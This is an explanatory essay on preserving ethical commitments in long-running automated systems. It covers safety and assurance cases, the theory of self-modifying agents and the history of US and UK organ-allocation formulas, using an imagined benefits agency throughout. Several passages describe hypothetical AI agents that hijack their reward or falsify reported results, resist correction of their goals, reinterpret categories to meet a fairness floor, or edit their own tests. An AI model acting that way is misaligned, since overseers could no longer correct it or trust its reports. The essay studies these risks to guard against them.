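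If the world model didn't allow for the factory closure, the proof would remain valid while the agency broke its promise. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues more generally that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail. A defender can reply that engineers must at least write down their assumptions to produce a proof, which lets others dispute them. That is an advantage over an optimistic forecast, but it is far from a guarantee that the agency will keep its promise.

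Later work has made limited progress. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved minimum levels of accuracy for them. The same proof strategies worked on 151 models trained from different random starting points, which is encouraging for anyone who has to repeat a proof after every retraining. But picking the largest number is far simpler than assessing a claim for benefits. The researchers also found that small errors in their understanding of a model added up, which could make the approach hard to extend to larger models.

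In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robotics, high-performance computing and communication networks. They found that the use of formal verification and runtime monitoring is still limited, and that the agents lack adequate safety guarantees when conditions change. They also discuss ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard whose approach is to define the conditions in which a system should work, detect when it leaves them, and switch to a safe fallback.

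The agency could copy this by sending all refusals to officers whenever the share of applicants with irregular incomes leaves the range covered by its proof. But its most useful proof is probably still the one for its invariant about reviews, which remains valid after retraining because it covers the case-handling software. It is much harder to say whether a system could prove anything about successors it designs itself.

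### Assurance cases for ethical commitments

Test results from past applicants support a promise about future applicants only under an assumption, which an assurance case makes explicit. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have long used assurance cases about safety, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

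*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to goals such as fairness. It divides the work into reflection, action and justification, and illustrates it with a hypothetical tool that ranks hospital patients by their risk of getting worse. The team's goal is that healthcare professionals' use of the tool can help advance health equity. This goal names the tool, the setting and the aim, because "the tool is fair" would be too vague.

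The team identifies which claims about the project and the tool must be true for the commitment to be kept, and acts on them. For example, it might ask clinicians and social care workers whether patients with poor access to diagnosis are missing from the training data. It then links each claim to evidence, such as a test report. One document can support several claims.

The most important step is to state the warrant, a term that Burr and Leslie take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A warrant is the assumption that allows a piece of evidence to support a claim. If a team claims that its model is fair because it was trained with a certain fairness constraint, the warrant is that the constraint is reliable and appropriate. Here is how the agency might argue that version 8 will keep its first commitment:

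| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | In every quarter, B's approval rate is at least 0.80 of A's |
| Claim about the system | Version 8 keeps the ratio above 0.80 for current applicants |
| Evidence | With 3,000 applicants from each group, the ratio was 0.88 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.93) |
| Warrant | Next quarter's applicants will resemble those in the trial |

A critic can accept the evidence but dispute the warrant, perhaps because a factory is about to close. Without the last row, readers could easily overlook this objection.

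Whoever writes an assurance case also has to decide what counts as part of the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely includes risks nobody involved can control. If the agency counted only its software as part of the system, the argument would still hold after the review office closed. The office therefore belongs inside the boundary, while the factory belongs outside it, as something to monitor.

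Burr and Leslie's hospital example shows how to build an argument but not whether building one improves anyone's treatment. They also note that reviewers who trust an argument's authors may accept some claims without documents. Leaving claims undocumented is risky for a system that may run for decades, because later reviewers won't know the authors and will have only the documents.

### Knowing when an argument has expired

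Burr and Leslie recommend setting thresholds for drift early in a project and revising them as monitoring results come in. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that links such monitoring to the safety case, the argument that a system is safe. The paper starts from the problem that developers in other industries usually write a safety case before release and seldom update it, since updating it by hand is expensive.

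Their system combines two ideas from self-driving vehicles. The first is automated checks for mismatches between the written argument and the current state of the system it describes. The second is safety performance indicators, which the vehicle-safety standard UL 4600 recommends. These are measurements with limits attached to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim may no longer hold, and people have to review the claim and any conclusions that depend on it.

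For version 8, the agency could attach an indicator to the warrant about future applicants. Suppose 20% of group B's applicants had irregular incomes in the trial, and the agency sets a limit of 25%. When the factory closes and the share reaches 31%, the argument for the 0.80 floor loses its support, possibly weeks before the quarterly ratio shows any harm. The agency could then retest version 8 on recent applicants.

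Too many indicators would bring back the problem of false alarms. If each of ten indicators has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the agency can expect six false alarms a year (10 × 12 × 0.05). Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a safety case about AI's offensive cyber capabilities, but they haven't yet shown that it can keep an argument current through years of real use. They also stress that the original argument has to be correct. If the argument leaves out an assumption, the indicators can't reveal when that assumption fails.

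### Safety cases before and during training

On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

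According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's initial guidelines cover how developers train models to behave as intended, contain them and monitor them. Developers would review training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a training task, and set up monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Models that recognise tests weaken all behavioural evidence, so OpenAI also wants developers to track this recognition and set blocking thresholds for it.

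Another recommendation is to store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can later overwrite them. The agency should do the same with its trial results, because someone checking an assurance case in fifteen years needs to know that the evidence is unchanged.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use by staff or customers. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is the company's own account, and the quality of the argument under review limits how much a review can show.

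Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to approve, and companies could continue dangerous work with the reviewers' approval. Long similarly argues that safety engineers run into unsolved scientific questions as soon as they apply their methods to highly capable AI.

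These are serious objections to relying on safety cases for frontier models. They apply less to the benefits agency's approvals and overdue reviews, because the agency can count these and will see a wrong prediction in the next quarter's figures. The objections are stronger for its promise of neutral summaries, where the evidence depends on people's judgment and on a language model that the agency can't inspect.

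Westover also expects that an industry standard for what a safety case should contain will be hard to write. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 already sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, but it is harder to decide how much evidence is enough for a particular AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to develop practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, without making them mandatory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety-focused standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

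The agency doesn't have to wait for either. It could publish its draft case for version 8, with the sample sizes and warrants, and give organisations that represent applicants a month to challenge it before the software refuses anyone.

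## Can a system that redesigns itself preserve its values?

At the benefits agency, people design each new version of the software and decide whether to release it. If the software designed its own successor, it might leave out a promise without anyone noticing. Most research on this possibility is theoretical and deals with agents, which are systems that choose actions by predicting how well each one serves a goal. A utility function represents the goal by giving every outcome a number. An agent "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that its utility function gives the first a higher number.

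### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that considers rewriting its own code predicts what the new version would do, then scores the result with the utility function it has now. Suppose an agent's goal is to decide as many of 10,000 yearly claims correctly as it can, and it has these options:

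| Rewrite | Correct decisions | Same-day decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Better code, same goal | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| New goal: decide claims on the same day | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The agent chooses better code over a new goal. The version with the new goal would get a perfect score by its own standard, but the present agent judges each version only by how many correct decisions it would make. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then probably kill someone.

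The most interesting exception in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) comes from Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may benefit from adding to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and showing this to its opponents, because the threat is then credible. Similarly, an agent that checks claims for fraud might adopt a desire for harsh penalties to deter false claims, and keep it after the penalties had started to hurt honest applicants.

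People often let their values drift, as Wikipedia also notes, partly because their goals can be inconsistent or unknown even to them. The argument for goal preservation therefore applies only to an agent that has a clear goal and can predict the effects of changing it. The agency's scoring model doesn't qualify, since it turns a file into a number and never compares possible versions of itself. Language models come closer, but the coding agents that Saebo and colleagues tested often dropped an instruction when comments in the code contained arguments against it.

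### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put the argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. All three value an action by the expected size of

utility of the next outcome + γ × value of everything after that

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. The agents differ in which utility function scores the future, and in which policy (rule for choosing actions) they expect their future selves to follow.

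In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. Suppose the claims agent finds a similar bug. It would then get only 5,000 decisions right, because good and bad decisions would score the same. Here is what each kind of agent would predict, ignoring γ and counting one year:

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it uses the bug |
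|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | 9,000 | 5,000 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and keep its maximum score, and people may find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it doesn't account for the effect on its later decisions, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent doesn't change its goal.

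Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions for that goal in the situations the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had already shown a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent keeps its utility function if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The later proof also covers agents that modify themselves when two options score equally.

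The proof assumes that the agent can correctly predict the effects of each change to itself, which is a strong assumption for software that rewrites complicated code. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess agent might keep its goal of winning but alter the chess program to report a win.

A realistic agent also protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers later want to correct the goal, it will resist. If they built it to learn its goal gradually, it may remove its own ability to learn. This is a serious problem for ethical continuity, which allows open revision. For example, if the agency raised its floor on approval ratios from 0.80 to 0.90, an agent built to maximise correct decisions subject to the old floor would have a reason to block the update.

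### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do, and the strictest method is proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Model-based Utility Functions* cites his conclusion that such a machine could change its utility function only after proving the change useful according to its current one.

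LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) why such an agent has trouble trusting its successors.

Suppose version 8 of a program takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build version 9, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. Version 8 can't work through every case that version 9 will ever meet, so it needs a general argument:

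1. Version 9 takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action that version 9 takes is safe.

Version 8 can confirm line 1 by reading version 9's code. Line 2 looks obvious to anyone who trusts T, but version 8 has to prove it from T itself. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

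> If T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.

Version 8 can therefore establish line 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. But then it would be doing the case-by-case work that it built version 9 to do.

The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", and carry out the following reasoning inside T:

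1. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then X is true". A technique of Kurt Gödel's makes this possible.
2. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, and the two together give a proof of X.
3. By the assumption, X is true if T proves it. So if T proves L, X is true.
4. That is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T proves L, X follows, and T has proved X.

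Version 8's designers can't solve this problem by making line 2 an axiom for every statement. T would then include "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so version 8 could also prove that refusing all applicants is safe.

There are several ways round the obstacle, and each has a cost:

| Way round | What it gives up |
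|---|---|
| The successor uses weaker axioms | Strength in each generation, and any generations after the last usable set of axioms |
| The successor must use the same proof checker, which the parent trusts without proof | A proof that the successor is safe, and the chance to improve the checker |
| Each version assumes that some unspecified, finite number of generations remain, and trusts its successor for one fewer | Guarantees about an unlimited future |
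| Agents use probabilities instead of proofs | Certainty |

A version can approve a successor that has weaker axioms. Suppose version 8 has all of T plus the axiom "everything T proves is true". It can then prove that version 9, which uses only T, is safe. Version 10 would need still weaker axioms for version 9 to approve it. A program that started with 25 such axioms, each covering the system below it, could approve 25 generations.

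Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered their technical solutions partial and left open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that learns to trust its own future estimates. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is far too slow for practical use.

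The obstacle matters much less if people accept good evidence instead of proof. The agency's proof about reviews also avoids the obstacle, since it covers one rule in one program and doesn't require trust in everything the program might prove. The case for general proofs gets stronger as rewrites accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a commitment, the total risk is about 0.25% over 25 yearly rewrites and 63% over 10,000 rewrites. The obstacle is therefore mainly a problem for systems that rewrite themselves thousands of times with nobody checking in between.

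### When the concepts behind a goal disappear

Even if an agent protects its goal perfectly, the goal may stop making sense. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that predicts the world with a model, or ontology, made up of certain objects and states. Its designers may define its goal in terms of those objects and states. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old terms may have no clear counterpart, and the agent can't plan until it has settled what the goal now means. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

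The agency's first commitment could run into one. Suppose its old records put everyone in group A or B, and a new national register uses three categories, P, Q and R. P clearly corresponds to A, and R to B. Q contains people of mixed background, whom clerks used to put in either A or B. The agency approves 400 of 800 applicants from P, 60 of 200 from Q and 336 of 800 from R.

| Where people in Q count | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | Ratio |
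|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | 460 / 1,000 = 46.0% | 336 / 800 = 42.0% | 0.91 |
| Half in each, with equal approval rates | 430 / 900 = 47.8% | 366 / 900 = 40.7% | 0.85 |
| All in B | 400 / 800 = 50.0% | 396 / 1,000 = 39.6% | 0.79 |

The agency makes the same decisions in every row, but whether it keeps its promise depends on the translation. Software that chose the translation itself while trying to meet the floor of 0.80 would have an incentive to count people from Q in group A, and it could do so without changing the number 0.80 or the word "ratio".

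The proof by Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because their utility functions score sequences of actions and observations, which are always described in the same terms. Most ethical commitments are about people, and the way records describe people changes. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving these crises. A sensible procedure for the agency would be to classify applicants under both systems for a year, publish the ratio under each translation, and have people choose a translation by consulting the reason for the promise in the value register. If the agency made the promise because employers discriminate against people with any family link to group B, then Q belongs with B, and the agency is breaking its promise.

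### Inherited principles

The journal *AI and Ethics* published a proposal for "genetic responsibility" in 2025. It borrows the idea of inheritance and divides an AI system's principles into immutable ones, which must stay the same across generations, and mutable ones. The agency might make human review immutable and the exact floor on approval ratios mutable. A team building version 9 would then know which promises it must carry over and which it may propose to change.

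Even with the division, it is still hard to check what version 9 has inherited. Biologists can compare a gene in a parent and a child, but a trained model's weights usually have no separate section that contains the principle of human review. If the principle is a written text, the agency can confirm that both versions have the same text, but they may still behave differently. It can test their behaviour only on a sample of cases, and training can also pass on traits that nobody intended.

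An immutable principle could also go through an ontological crisis. The sentence "a person can review every refusal" might stay the same for decades while software takes over deciding which claims are complete enough to count as refusals. To test whether each immutable principle is inherited, the agency would have to give it a definition, a test and a pass mark, and decide who may update them when the definition stops working. Otherwise, an operator could call a principle immutable and still let it lose its effect.

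### How self-editing software chooses its successors

Real systems that edit themselves generally do so without proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe recent research in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Each rewrite adds a branch to a tree of versions, and the software mostly builds on the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. This assumes that a high-scoring version will also produce good successors. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score doesn't closely match how well its successors do, so they propose judging a version by its descendants' results.

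This selection rewards programming skill and does not protect commitments that no test measures. Suppose a self-editing agent maintains the benefits software and ranks its rewrites by accuracy. It would rank a version with 92% accuracy and an approval ratio of 0.75 above one with 91% and 0.85. The agency could prevent this by discarding every version whose approval ratio is below the floor before ranking the rest.

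Judging a version by its descendants might also be useful for ethical commitments. One version may have a ratio of 0.85 but produce successors at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.74, perhaps because its code makes the floor easy to remove. Another may have a ratio of 0.82 and produce successors that all stay above 0.80. A test of the two versions alone would favour the first, although the second is better to build on. Wang and colleagues studied programming ability, so this is only an idea to test.

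Developers have started to give AI systems a larger role in building their successors. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude heavily for its own coding. Whether the next model keeps the values of the last one is a separate question from how much of the work an AI system does.

An agency that let software write its own updates would need to keep the tests, pass marks and stored results where the software can't edit them. Otherwise the software could change them to meet every target without treating applicants any better, just as the chess agent alters the program that reports its wins.

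## What has happened to ethical commitments in algorithms that ran for decades?

Organ allocation is one of the few fields where software has ranked people for decades under largely the same written principles, while its operators kept replacing the formulas. A patient's rank can decide whether they live. US hospitals carried out over 42,000 transplants in 2022, and 103,327 people were still waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* (2025).

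### The written principles

The U.S. *National Organ Transplant Act* (1984) provided for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which keeps a national list of people who need organs and uses a computer to match them with organs under "established medical criteria". The Act also requires the network to publish data on transplants. It asked a temporary task force to recommend ways of making allocation equitable, but did not include the word "equitable" in the duty to allocate organs.

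Congress added the system's central ethical commitment, equitable allocation, through an open revision in 1988, four years after the system was established in law. The 1984 text required the regional organisations that recover donor organs to allocate them "among transplant centers and patients". The amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2009) show that the 1988 revision required these organisations to allocate organs "equitably among transplant patients".

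A federal regulation of 1999, known as the Final Rule, made the commitment more specific. As the Federal Register (1999) explains, the rule leaves the design of allocation policies to the network. The current text, in eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, requires those policies to:

- follow sound medical judgment and make the best use of donated organs
- avoid wasted organs and futile transplants
- rank patients from most to least urgent, by measurable medical criteria where possible
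- ignore where a patient lives, except as far as the other principles require
- undergo periodic review

These principles can conflict, since the sickest patient may also be the least likely to survive the operation. The rule sets no formula for balancing them, so the network can change its formulas without changing the principles. The network must report how close the current policy comes to the goals and how much a proposed change should improve on that. It must also consider protecting people already on the list from losing out under new rules.

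### How a score becomes a ranking

Before 2002, liver allocation relied partly on doctors' subjective judgments and mostly came down to waiting time, as the surgeon Julie Heimbach recalls in Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022). The network replaced this with the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which estimates a patient's risk of dying soon from three blood tests:

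MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear waste, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. A patient with values of 3.0, 1.8 and 1.5 scores 4.2 + 6.6 + 3.9 + 6.4 = 21. Among patients who could accept a particular liver, those with higher scores generally get the offer first. The score therefore expresses the principle of ranking by urgency as a number that anyone with the test results can check.

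### The liver score and women

Muscles produce creatinine, and women have less muscle on average. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* identifies this as the main reason women received too few points. Suppose the patient above is a man, and a woman with equally damaged kidneys has a creatinine level of 1.2 instead of 1.5, which gives her a score of 19. The network was still ranking by urgency, but its measure of urgency was less accurate for women.

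Researchers disagree about how much of women's disadvantage MELD created. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0* describes it as new, while *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites evidence that women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterward. Either way, the change to a more objective score left women worse off relative to men. Cynthia Moylan and colleagues reported in 2008, six years after the change, that women on the list were more likely than men to die or become too sick for surgery. The network adopted a correction 15 years after that report.

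The correction, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023. It gives women 1.33 extra points, adds a blood test for albumin, and changes the weights of the existing tests. For patients with an albumin level of 3.5, the new weight on creatinine is 11.14, so the gap between the two patients above would be 11.14 × ln(1.5/1.2) = 2.5 points before the 1.33 points are added and 1.2 points after. A flat bonus fits the average woman, so it will be too small for some women and too large for others.

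Women fared better in the year after MELD 3.0 was introduced than in the year before, according to a comparison by Allison Kwong and colleagues reported in The Hospitalist. Women's share of transplants rose from 37.3% to 42.1%, and the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 13.5% to 9.1%. But women's share of new registrations also rose, from 40.4% to 43.7%, which would have increased their share of transplants under the old score too. Kwong attributed only part of the improvement to MELD 3.0.

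AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024), a press release from the American liver society, described waitlist deaths for women as now similar to men's. But Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) state in the subtitle of *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* that the new score "fails to improve survival for waitlisted women". It seems safe to say that women's access to transplants has improved, but not that the disparity in survival has gone. Body size may explain part of the remaining disparity, because small patients can't accept many of the livers on offer. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025) study sex and body size together in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*.

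Because the repair made sex worth points in the score, the network also had to define sex for transgender patients. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reply* that the network replaced the field "Gender" with "Birth sex" and added another, "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation".

### The race coefficient in kidney allocation

A patient can survive for years on dialysis, so kidney allocation depends heavily on waiting time. For adults, waiting time starts when they begin dialysis or, once they are registered, when their kidney function falls to 20 mL/min or below. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine and call the result the eGFR.

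Two widely used formulas, from 1999 and 2009, raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients. The first came from a study with 197 Black participants, whose creatinine levels were higher than those of white participants with the same measured kidney function. Poff (2022), in *Establish OPTN Requirement for Race-Neutral Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations*, notes that these participants didn't represent the Black population and that the researchers lacked data on other influences on creatinine, such as diet and medication.

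The later formula raised the estimate by as much as 16%. An estimate of 19 without the increase became 19 × 1.16 = 22, so the patient's waiting time didn't start to count. To qualify, the patient's estimate without the increase had to fall to 20 / 1.16 = 17.2. If kidney function declined by 2 units a year, the increase delayed this by 1.4 years.

The network's commitment to equity had not changed, and its own policy didn't mention race here. The policy set the threshold at 20 but let each hospital choose the formula, so unfairness could enter through a standard medical calculation. An auditor who checked only the network's ranking software would have found nothing wrong.

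Outside researchers pressed the issue of race-based formulas in 2019, and the main US kidney organisations took it up in July 2020. The network formed a working group in March 2021 and banned the formulas from 27 July 2022, 23 years after the first one appeared.

The ban helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that patients already on the list had lost. From January 2023, hospitals had to look for old test results and backdate the start of waiting time for Black patients who would have qualified sooner. The network's committees had first proposed making this voluntary because they expected large hospitals to object. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) reports that public comments overwhelmingly favoured a requirement, and the committees changed the proposal.

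In the first year, 13,528 patients had their waiting time corrected (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*). The median correction was 1.7 years and the largest was 21 years. All 230 active kidney programmes attested that they had reviewed their lists and submitted every required correction.

That attestation can be true even when many patients get nothing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction, but 104 of them lacked the laboratory records to support one. Only 109 got waiting time back, and nine had already died. A hospital can't restore waiting time that it can't document, which is a strong reason to keep the inputs to old decisions as well as the decisions.

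Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* describes a later national study that counted over 21,000 corrected candidates and associated the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. HCPLive (2026) reports that the same study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other candidates. These findings are better evidence of the policy's effect than a count of corrected patients who received kidneys, since some would have received one anyway.

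The network's own figures also show how easily a fairness test can miss a problem like this. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, gives each group's chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of joining the list:

| Group | Year before the ban | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| White candidates | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Asian candidates | 18.0% | 21.3% |

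Before the ban, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate was 23.7 / 20.6 = 1.15, so a floor of 0.80 like the benefits agency's would not have flagged a problem. The ratio was probably this high because about three-quarters of Black candidates joined the list after starting dialysis, and their time on dialysis counted once they joined. They had already waited for years, so they could receive a kidney fairly soon after joining. Detecting the harm required measuring from the onset of kidney failure rather than from registration.

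The rise was as large for Asian candidates, whom the ban didn't target, as for Black candidates. Li also warns that the ban overlapped with the waiting-time corrections and that deaths on the list fell for every group, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of either policy.

Patients still have limited means of checking whether their hospital has met its obligations. The rules didn't explicitly require hospitals to tell each patient whether they had found a basis for a correction. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposes requiring this, along with written procedures for finding old records.

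### The lung score and blood type

In March 2023 the network introduced a composite score for lungs. The score adds points for urgency, expected survival after transplant, biological disadvantages such as a rare immune profile, access for children and former living donors, and efficient transport of the organ. It removed hard geographical boundaries, in line with the Final Rule's principle about place of residence, but it also removed a protection for patients with blood type O.

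Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, but those lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Suppose 20 type O patients and 20 type A patients have similar scores, and ten pairs of type A lungs arrive, followed by ten pairs of type O lungs. The first ten pairs go to type A patients. The remaining ten type A patients then compete with all 20 type O patients for the type O lungs. Type O patients can expect about seven of those pairs, which leaves type A patients with about 13 of the 20 pairs overall. The old system offered lungs first to patients with an identical blood type within each distance zone, which would have given each group ten.

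The composite score included points for blood type, but they were too few to replace the old protection. The network noticed within months that type O patients were now at a disadvantage, and in September 2023 it gave them more points.

### Organs that bypass the list

A fair ranking protects patients only if people follow it. The regional organisations that recover organs sometimes skip the patients at the top and offer an organ to a hospital they expect to accept it quickly, a practice called allocation out of sequence. This can be justified because an organ lasts only hours outside the body and the Final Rule also requires the network to avoid waste.

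But the exception has become common. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that organisations had skipped patients in nearly 20% of deceased-donor transplants the previous year, about six times as often as a few years earlier. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, had directed it in August 2024 to address the practice. Defenders argue that strict adherence would waste organs, and this may well be true of a damaged kidney that dozens of hospitals have refused. But the share of recovered kidneys that nobody used also rose over those years, so skipping patients hasn't solved the waste.

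A test of the ranking software would miss decisions that staff make by hand. Suppose the benefits agency's software decides 800 applications from each group and approves 400 from A and 380 from B, a ratio of 0.95. To save time, staff decide another 200 from each group by hand, and approve 120 from A and 30 from B. Overall, the agency approves 520 from A and 410 from B, a ratio of 0.79. Every version of the software could pass its tests while the agency broke its promise, and no one would notice without counting the manual decisions too.

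### Britain's liver score and younger patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, has used a Transplant Benefit Score for livers since March 2018. The score estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, and subtracts how long they would live without it. Here are two invented patients:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
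|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years, with transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Next 5 years, without | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Five-year benefit | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Next 20 years, with transplant | 16 | 10 |
| Next 20 years, without | 3 | 1.7 |
| Twenty-year benefit | 13 | 8.3 |

The older patient ranks first under the five-year limit and second under a longer one. In a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia and colleagues modelled the score and found that age strongly affected priority, in favour of older patients. Also in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the five-year limit, because it leaves out a young person's extra decades of life.

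NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme mainly by arguing that fewer people die while waiting. That is important, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because total deaths can fall while younger patients wait longer. There is a reasonable case for a limit, as predictions over 20 years are much less certain than predictions over five. Still, unlike MELD's error with creatinine, this disadvantage follows from how the designers defined benefit, so more accurate blood tests wouldn't remove it.

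### What made the repairs possible

The three American repairs took very different lengths of time:

| Rule | In use from | Problem reported | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race coefficient | 1999 | By 2019 | 2022–2023 |
| MELD | 2002 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Lung composite score | March 2023 | Within months | September 2023 |

Public rules and data helped in every case. Outsiders could recalculate a MELD score or an eGFR and compare it with what happened to patients. The transplant network also records deaths among people who never received an organ. Most lenders and benefits offices have no equivalent record for the people they refuse.

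Critics could take their findings to standing committees. The network's Minority Affairs Committee co-sponsored both kidney reforms, and federal law requires the network to choose committee chairs so as to preserve "continuity of leadership". Few operators of automated decision systems seem to have a permanent body that includes the people affected.

The network also schedules follow-up reviews. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) is one such review, for the liver score. For the ban on race-based formulas, the plan called for reviews at about six months, one year and two years. Those reviews would miss a problem that developed in the fifth year, and fairness drift can easily take that long.

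However, MELD had public rules, good data and a committee, and women still waited 15 years for a fix after the problem was published. The Final Rule requires periodic review but doesn't say how often, and it sets no deadline for acting on a finding. A benefits agency that copied the network's committees could add a deadline. Within six months of credible evidence that a group is being treated worse, the committee would have to publish either a repair or its reasons for leaving the rule unchanged.

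## Should commitments be fixed, and who may change them?

The American transplant network could correct its liver score because the formula was not permanent. But patients would have had much less protection if a committee could have dropped the duty to allocate organs equitably as easily as it changed the weight on a blood test. The benefits agency must decide how difficult each of its commitments should be to change.

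### Why an operator might tie its own hands

A fixed commitment is most useful when keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose human review costs the agency €2 million a year and the agency's budget falls by the same amount. If the director can revise the commitment, ending reviews is the quickest way to balance the budget. The people who made the commitment may have wanted to rule out that choice because they knew it would be tempting.

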